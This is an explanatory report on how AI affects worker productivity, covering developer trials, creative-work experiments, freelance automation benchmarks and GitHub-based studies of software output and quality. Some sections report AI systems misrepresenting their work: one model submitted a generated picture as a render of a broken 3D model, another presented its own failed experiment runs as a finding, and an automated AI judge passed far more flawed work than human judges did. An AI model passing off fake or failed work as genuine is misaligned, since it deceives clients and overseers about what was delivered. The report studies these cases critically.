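The ten developers who returned for the second trial took 18% less time with AI, whereas the full group of 16 took 19% more in the first. But both confidence intervals for the second trial include zero. METR thinks its new figures understate the time saved, mainly because of which developers and tasks were left out. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay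 from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers unwilling to work without AI.

Missing tasks can make a trial understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the other five. AI saves 25% overall, but if the developer withholds four of the five tasks it speeds up from the trial, the trial will show a saving of only about 8%.

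Agents also made it unclear how much time developers spent on each task, because a developer can set an agent to work on one task and turn to another while waiting. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias. TFD found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. Assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones that gained most, TFD estimated a saving of 20%, but described this as a rough figure that leans high. The data can't show how much time AI would have saved on tasks that developers never submitted.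 Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90%, far more than any estimate from the tasks METR observed.

METR now believes that AI speeds developers up. In February 2026 it said that developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from newer models as "material". METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and having each developer work either always or never with AI, although the last design would make it even harder to recruit people who like AI.

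For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR reviewed internal data, most of which Anthropic then had it redact. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. This is strong evidence that AI now helps some of the world's best-equipped programmers, but the estimates are for the whole company and don't measure how much faster any one programmer finishes a task.

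### Felt speed and useful speed

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than anything the METR trials measured. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three versions of the question, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR was then measuring a slowdown among a different group of developers.

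METR doubts the higher answers. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR's staff could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

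An honest report of speed can still mislead, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose an analyst spends an eight-hour day on reports. With AI, she finishes them in six hours and uses the other two to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. She is 1.33 times as fast on her old tasks. Including the dashboard, she does 18 hours' worth of manual work in eight, which is 2.25 times as fast. But she would never have spent ten hours building the dashboard by hand. If it is worth as much to her employer as four hours of reports, her day's work is 1.5 times as valuable as before.

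In a May 2026 note, METR argued that the gain in value should generally be larger than the speedup on old tasks and smaller than the speedup on new ones. When people are asked how much faster AI makes them, they probably think of the new tasks, so an employer who sets pay or staffing by their answers will expect too much.

### Illustrators who stopped early

Workers can also use AI to gain free time. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, ran an experiment with 219 professional and student artists in China and tracked the quality of each picture as it developed. Each artist drew two illustrations of scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first without AI. For the second, 168 artists had access to Tiamat, a program that generates images from written descriptions, and the other 51 again worked without it. The artists recorded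 their screens or desks, and expert judges, who did not know which pictures involved AI, scored snapshots taken at 15-minute intervals on a scale of 0 to 100.

Artists using AI reached an average score of 53 within 15 minutes, which took them an hour without it. After that, their pictures improved slowly, and by about 60 minutes further gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without AI, pictures kept improving until about the two-hour mark. The lead from AI therefore shrank, and among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the difference in quality was no longer significant.

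The artists responded by stopping sooner. Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes, and 77% of the artists who used it spent less time than they had on their first picture. Without AI, most had used all the time allowed, but with AI a second large group finished at around an hour. For 36%, the final picture scored lower than the one they had drawn without AI.

Chen and colleagues argue that these artists could have done better work but chose to stop. At every point in time, the average picture made with AI was at least as good as the average picture made without it, so the tool was not holding the artists back. They also seem to have made the same trade-off between time and quality with and without AI. In both cases, an artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when the picture had improved by ten points less over the previous 15 minutes. With AI, the improvements became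 smaller sooner, so the artists stopped earlier. If the tool had simply made them worse, many should have worked as long as before and still produced a weaker picture, but only about 6% spent more time and got a lower score.

The 36% figure overstates the harm, however. The two pictures showed different scenes, and in the group that never had AI, scores on the first picture only loosely predicted scores on the second. If AI had no effect on quality, about half of the artists would score lower the second time by chance. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations with AI, which was not statistically significant. On average, the artists benefited mostly by saving time rather than by making better pictures.

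They also had limited reason to do otherwise. Each received 100 yuan (about $14) for taking part, and only eight pictures in each round won prizes, so most artists were unlikely to earn more by spending another hour on small improvements. A freelancer who earns a fixed fee per picture is in a similar position. A client who wants slightly higher quality may have to pay extra for it, and Chen and colleagues suggest that firms will have to choose between aiming for excellence and settling for "good enough".

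Effort can also fall when AI does the judging. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a graduate student would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). Their captions scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's captions of equal length, whether people or an AI did the scoring. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with people. Cheap automatic checks can thus lower the quality of work as well as the cost of checking it.

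### Novices and experts

In most of these experiments the weakest workers gained most. AI supplied what they lacked, such as a good agent's way of handling an angry customer or the ability to organize an argument on paper. But Cruces and colleagues also list studies that found the opposite pattern. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) examined records of more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of benefit for beginners. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. The adviser helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

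Part of the conflict probably comes from how much the user has to add to the AI's answer. A support agent can often send a suggested reply as it stands. An entrepreneur who receives ten pieces of advice has to pick the one that fits the business, and a poor choice costs money. Anand and Idan (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that this skill varies a lot. They had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill in questioning the model and in filtering and verifying its answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little, and some may have done worse with AI. Giving participants a map of the subject's main concepts narrowed the differences, so firms may be able to help weaker users by standardizing how they work.

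Researchers mean different things by "expert". In the consulting study it meant a high score on an earlier task, in the support study mostly time on the job, and in the Argentine study a better education. The developers in METR's study were experts in one program, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Someone with 20 years of experience who works on an unfamiliar program might gain as much from AI as a novice.

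The effect on inequality may also change as AI improves. In Benzell and Myers's (2026) model, it depends on what AI can do and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Improvements in AI can first narrow the gap between workers and then widen it, or the reverse. The experiments support Autor's view that AI can let people with less training do better work, but mainly on tasks where they can use its output without much judgment of their own. Employers could also hand those tasks over to AI altogether more easily than others.

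### What the experiments leave out

Apart from the studies inside companies, most of these experiments used tasks that took between 20 minutes and two and a half hours. Tasks this short can show whether someone writes a good email, but not whether a project is in better shape a year later. The tools are also now old. METR's first trial involved models from early 2025, Cruces and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and the artists worked with an image generator from 2024. Newer models probably save more time. It is unknown whether they have also closed the gap between felt and measured speed, because the developers who use them most refuse to work without them, as a controlled trial would require.

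Timing one worker also misses the extra work created for others. According to the literature review in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), studies of AI coding reliably find short-term gains in speed, but their findings on quality depend on what the researchers measure and for how long. One study it covers found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards, and that experienced core developers did a disproportionate share of it. METR's trials counted the time developers spent on their own changes, including corrections after review, but not the reviewers' time.

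The main limitation is that the experimenters either fixed the amount of work in advance or studied firms too briefly for prices and staffing to adjust. If support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100, but the 15% figure doesn't show whether a firm would dismiss the other 13 or answer more customers.

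## How often finished AI work meets a professional standard

To replace a worker with AI, an employer needs AI that can finish the work alone. Several research groups test this by giving a model a whole assignment and having people compare the result with what a paid professional produced. In the best published results, the share of AI work that met the professional standard ranges from about 16% for freelance projects to more than 70% for short office tasks. Most of that gap comes from the kind of assignment.

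### Work that clients had already paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on real freelance jobs. Researchers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample consisted of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. The researchers rejected more than half of what they collected and kept 240 projects. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some cost more than $10,000.

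The researchers excluded work that needs a team, physical presence or conversation with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. They also excluded back-end programming because it was hard to review on their platform. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the most common include video, graphic design, computer-aided design, game development and architecture. The index therefore covers design well but includes no customer service or project management.

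An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must do the work without asking questions. Three judges then compare the result with the freelancer's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, the judges have to forgive similar ones in the AI's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes.

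The judges' 94.4% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who each failed 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring: they rechecked every pass, and when they looked again at 50 randomly chosen projects, they found no good AI work that the judges had wrongly failed.

In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and simple interactive charts. Their failures included an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes and a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Scale AI describes a jewelry job in which an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a photograph of a ring. The agent ignored the photograph and submitted two newly generated rings that didn't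 match each other.

### The rise to 15.8%

By July 2026 the best rate was six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent | Results published | Spending limit per project | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | $30 | 6 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | $50 | 15 | 6.3% |
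| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | $50 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $150 | 38 | 15.8% |

Early reports found that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of freelance projects. The team had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in late July. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best achievable rate is probably higher now.

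Better models account for only part of the rise, because the researchers also gave the AI agents more time, more software and feedback on their drafts. In 2025 an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to generate, and the researchers' own computer-use agent had a default time limit of an hour. In 2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The researchers also added a second agent that criticizes each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. The Center for AI Safety says this improves results, but it hasn't published how much of the gain came from the new setup.

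The higher budgets make AI less economical. Suppose a client has a project that a freelancer would do for $200. The client first spends the full $150 on Fable 5, then hires the freelancer if the result isn't good enough. The client still needs the freelancer 84% of the time, so the average bill is about $318. At that spending and success rate, trying AI first would save money only on projects for which a freelancer would charge more than about $950. This calculation somewhat overstates the cost of trying AI, since $150 is a ceiling and many projects cost less to run, but it also leaves out the client's time for checking.

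Trying AI makes more financial sense on expensive projects. On a $10,000 job, a 15.8% chance of success is worth $1,580, ten times the maximum cost of trying. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer, so large jobs may be reasonable to try. In the 2025 round, however, the 2.5% of projects that Manus passed accounted for only 1.2% of the money, which is some evidence against this. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with what they call autoflation, which takes the cheaper of the freelancer's price and the cost of an acceptable AI version. It leaves out money spent on failed attempts, so it can show a saving where a real client would have lost money.

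In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) asks what will happen to online employment when the rate reaches 80%, and bets that AI will gain useful skills faster than people find new things to be better at. He may be right, but as Mazeika and colleagues point out, even a rate of 100% would not show whether AI can do the kinds of work that the index excludes.

### The faked render and the lenient judge

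One architecture project in the index asks for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The designer is supposed to build a 3D model of the room and render the images from it, so that the client sees what the design would look like. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen model with no surface textures. It then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render. A client who looked only at the picture might well have approved it.

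Catching this requires opening the 3D file and comparing it with the picture. Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center set the judge's strictness so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, in line with the human judges. On two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human judges passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they passed 8.33%.

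The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for deciding which one to buy. It would be a bad way to decide which work to send to customers, because human judges would have failed at least 28 of the roughly 43 GPT-5.5 projects it passed. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack when doing it. Automated grading is less of a problem for ordinary documents. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, a test of office tasks, agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI does not treat it as a full substitute for them.

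This means that checking AI work is hard for employers to automate. The fault in GPT-5.5's render was in a file that a hurried reviewer might not open, and a judge with a fixed level of strictness became too lenient as the models it graded improved.

### Sixty-five percent of a job

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI prices, tests AI on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents real tasks from Ho's own job. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch scores the AI's output against the same requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

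In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style to work from and still crammed far too much into one graphic. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, also fell short in November, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

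AI can meet 65% of requirements and still have an automation rate of 16%, because the first measure gives partial credit. Suppose a job has ten requirements and AI meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 65%, AI meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how the share of jobs that meet every requirement can stay close to zero while quality improves steadily, and then rise quickly.

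OSWorld 2.0, a test Clark describes, shows the same pattern. Its 108 computer tasks include document preparation, customer support and administrative work, and take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The best setup, which used Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Unlike in the Remote Labor Index, performance fell sharply on longer tasks, perhaps because they required the agent to keep track of many items and changing instructions.

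Epoch's average also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI can do reliably, the average could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the staff's routine work.

### Short office tasks and code

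AI models score much higher on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied assignments typical of their work, such as a legal document, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same field then compared the AI's version with a human one without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on just under half of the tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, it reported that the model did so on about 71% of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

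Several differences between the tests help explain this gap. GDPval assignments take a professional about seven hours on average, while Remote Labor Index projects average 29. Most GDPval work ends in a document, which a language model can write directly, but a freelance project may require operating animation or engineering software. GDPval also supplies the information each task needs, whereas a clerk preparing a report may first have to find out which of three spreadsheets is current and whom to ask about a missing figure. Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that progress on tests of economically valuable work should track usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

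The choice of occupations also affects the results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's impact is uneven and that for many tasks it is already not worth paying for a model like Fable 5.2. Their test therefore concentrates on fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. That focus suits tracking the best models, but GDPval is more informative about ordinary office work because it covers a broader range of fields.

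In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that scores AI-written changes to a program by whether its maintainers would merge them. This is a stricter standard than whether the program runs, since maintainers may reject a working change that, for example, duplicates existing code or will be hard to modify later. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in a comparison Anthropic published in November. A team that used it for similar changes would still have to read all of them, because the team couldn't know in advance which were good.

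### The missing price

In all these tests, the judges assess whether the AI's work is up to standard, not what a buyer would pay for work that falls a little short. In the Remote Labor Index, a corrupted file gets the same grade as a competent video with slightly stiff animation, and the judges don't get to choose between a $200 version and a $20 one.

The failures from 2025 give a rough idea of how much of the rejected work might have found buyers. Across about 400 evaluations, 17.6% of the AI deliverables had technical or file problems and 35.7% were incomplete, and few buyers would want those at any price. Some had both faults, so between 47% and 64% of the deliverables were complete and usable as files. Nearly all of these still failed, mostly because of poor quality. A small firm that would otherwise have no advertisement might accept some of them for $20, if the saving outweighed the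 loss of quality and the cost of checking. Estimating how many buyers would do so requires records of actual purchases, such as those made by clients on freelance platforms after AI became available.

A person could also repair the AI's work, which the tests don't allow. Suppose a freelancer would do a $200 job in ten hours at $20 an hour. If AI produces most of it for $20 and the freelancer needs three hours to fix the rest, the total is $80. If the flaw is like the one in GPT-5.5's bathroom, which had no usable 3D model behind the picture, the freelancer may have to start over, bringing the total to $220. Both jobs count as failures in the automation rate.

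## Software teams: from code written to software used

In an ordinary software team, people check and repair what AI writes before customers get it, a step the tests of finished work did not allow. The team's tools also log almost every step, so researchers can measure how much of a gain in coding speed carries through to the finished product.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where developers store software projects and their full history. A developer saves a set of related edits as a commit, then puts one or more commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and merge. The team periodically packages the project as a numbered release that people can install.

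### Where the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools. The first was autocomplete, which the first version of GitHub Copilot offered in 2022. The second, from early 2025, was interactive agents, which edit several files and run tests while the developer supervises. The third was autonomous agents, which take a task, work alone and return a pull request.

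The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about equally active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison group, because many were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the change in weekly output from each developer's own earlier average, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
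|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The commit figures, added up and rounded, give the paper's headline gains of 40% for autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with all three. The large rise in lines of code means little because agents tend to write more lines than a person would for the same job.

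Some accounts of the paper say releases rose by 20%, while Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's Sloan School of Management, gives 30%. Both figures are in the paper. Interactive agents alone raised releases by 20%, and autocomplete added another 10%. Neither figure includes autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. The 30% should therefore be compared with the 145% gain in commits from the same two kinds of tool, although the paper's summary compares it with 180%. The 30% also applies to only a minority of developers, because the researchers had to leave out anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption.

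The percentages are averages across people, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The increase for full-time programmers is probably closer to 62%.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI features. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no lasting gain in commits. Developers who adopted Docker, a system for packaging software, showed a 23% gain. Even if all of that gain comes from when developers adopted the tool, most of the 109% gain for interactive agents remains.

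### The elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues derived their elasticity of substitution from the autocomplete figures alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. In their model, each later stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. They assumed that every stage does this in the same way, and found that an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output best reproduced the shrinking gains.

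With those values, a 228% gain in lines of code should produce gains of about 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). The fit is good, but the model is simple and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The same formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Autocomplete had therefore already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster typing could. For releases to rise further, AI has to help with the steps after coding. Interactive agents help with some of these, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer, and they raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move resources toward merging, releasing and maintaining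 software.

### Smaller estimates from broader samples

Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a much smaller effect. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions, the small self-contained blocks that make up a program. Their human-written examples were functions from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. By the end of 2024, the classifier attributed 29% of US developers' new Python functions to AI.

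Using AI for 29% of their code, rather than none, was associated with a 3.6% rise in developers' quarterly commits. The entire increase came from experienced developers, whose commits rose 6.2%, although newcomers used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27% for the most experienced). Daniotti and colleagues think senior developers are quicker to spot mistakes in AI code.

Several differences help explain why this estimate is a tenth of the 36% for autocomplete. Daniotti and colleagues studied developers in general, while Demirer and colleagues followed people who had just subscribed to Copilot and gave the least active as much weight as the busiest. Correcting for the classifier's errors also raises the estimate substantially.

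*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's output from week to week. For the same measured coding time, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks without it. Because each engineer is compared only with themselves, the difference can't be explained by better engineers choosing Copilot. However, engineers may use Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suit it, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

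### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little effect. Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. By comparing AI users with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once.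 Better models or AI reviewers may have caused it, but the researchers can't confirm this from the data. The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is roughly $19 per pull request, which is small compared with a programmer's pay but more than ten times as much as nine months earlier.

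Reviewers had more trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 11 pull requests that had no human review before, there were now about 99. Many of the remaining human reviews were brief. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

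Changes that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer between first human review and merging than the same developer's other changes of similar size. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from the reviewing itself. The delay for human reviewers may be longer than this estimate, because late in the study the company began letting AI approve some changes, which sped them up.

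### Why steady reverts are weak evidence

At this company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly, and it did not rise among developers who adopted AI. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out slower damage.

Teams mostly revert a change when it breaks something soon and visibly. If a defect turns up three months later, other code often depends on the change, so developers patch the defect instead of reverting the change, and the patch counts as an ordinary bug fix. Code that works but is hard to modify may never be reverted. Teams are also less likely to notice a fault if nobody has read the code. The number of failures can grow even while the failure rate stays the same. If 2% of changes go wrong, 1,000 changes produce 20 failures and 3,100 produce 62.

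Bug fixes at the company grew faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones, and the company's records don't show which.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, traced lines of code in 182 open-source projects over about a year. Later changes replaced AI agents' lines about as often as human ones, but bug fixes replaced AI lines at a 51% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI lines and 2.7% of human lines. People made more than half of these fixes to AI code.

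The estimated revert rate was also 42% higher for AI code, but reverts were so rare that the data were consistent with a rate anywhere from 43% lower to three and a half times as high. A team that tracked only reverts could easily have missed the difference in bugs.

Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged 10 percentage points more of their pull requests without review, AI code needed about 6% more later changes relative to human code. This is a correlation, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

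Other evidence is kinder to AI. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and by people, and found reverts within 90 days after:

- 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex
- 11.5% of those by people
- 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent from Cognition

The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Developers choose which tasks to give each agent, so the gap between Codex and Devin may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. The measure is also crude because it relies on the wording of later commits to the file that changed most.

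Kraishan also found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than people's code did. But dividing by lines favors large changes, and the median pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that when a person fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This suggests that AI commits don't introduce more bugs than human ones. However, the figure includes only fixes made by people, and Xia and Miller found that agents did nearly half of the bug fixing on code written by agents.

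### Code that is harder to change

Code can also become harder to work with before anything breaks. Researchers measure this with programs that scan code without running it. These programs flag likely faults and score how hard the code is to follow, based on features such as conditions nested inside other conditions.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Two months later, that gain had disappeared. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both remained higher.

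Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. After accounting for a project's size and pace, the researchers found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. They estimated that extra complexity and warnings slow later work, but that complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using it.

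In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used the same method to study coding agents. Commits rose by 36% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, and by a statistically insignificant 3% in projects that already used AI code editors. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Warnings rose by 18% to 19% in both, but the increase was statistically significant only in the first group. Some differences between the projects and their comparison group appeared before adoption, which weakens the case that agents caused all of these changes.

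Neither study found a significant rise in duplicated code, a common worry about AI.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), by contrast, reports a controlled experiment in which code written with AI was not consistently easier or harder for the next developer to build on. The experiment had 151 participants, most of them professionals. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then extended the results without AI. Adding a single feature, though, leaves little time for complexity to accumulate.

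How a team uses AI may affect how much quality suffers. *A Few Pages of Markdown* links a smaller loss of quality to projects that store written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. But these files don't guarantee a smaller loss, since every project in the Cursor study had them (the researchers used the files to identify projects).

The open-source findings may not carry over to companies. The median project in the Cursor study had three contributors, and most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, before the current models were released. Newer models may write cleaner code, but developers now merge far more AI-written code with less human review.

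### More apps, the same amount of use

Because a release matters to customers only if they use it, Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four software marketplaces. New iPhone apps ran at 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps declined for years to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

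The researchers then totaled the use each month's new products attracted in their first three months, counting ratings for iPhone apps and downloads for the others. The totals for iPhone and Android were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome continued an earlier decline. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps aren't reaching users. That is probably right, but some people may still have gained. If 14% of 100,000 apps reach ten ratings instead of 21% of 40,000, the number that do rises from 8,400 to 14,000. More apps may have found a small audience while total use stayed flat, and some users may have found an app that suited them better. Three months is also a short time for people to discover a new app.

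The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or just harder to find. Either way, the increase in new apps has so far not led people to use more of them. This weakens the hope that software is like cotton in 1810, with a large unmet demand that lower prices could satisfy. But many apps were already free, so cheaper coding could not lower their price, and people have limited time to spend on their phones.

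Businesses that couldn't afford custom software would be a better test, but these data don't cover them or the programs that companies write for their own use. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the researchers could count the changes but couldn't measure how much they were worth to customers.

Developers' workload depends more on how much software customers want than on the number of commits. If each developer can ship 30% more releases, customers would have to want 30% more releases to keep the same number of developers as busy as before, unless repairing and maintaining the extra code fills the time saved.

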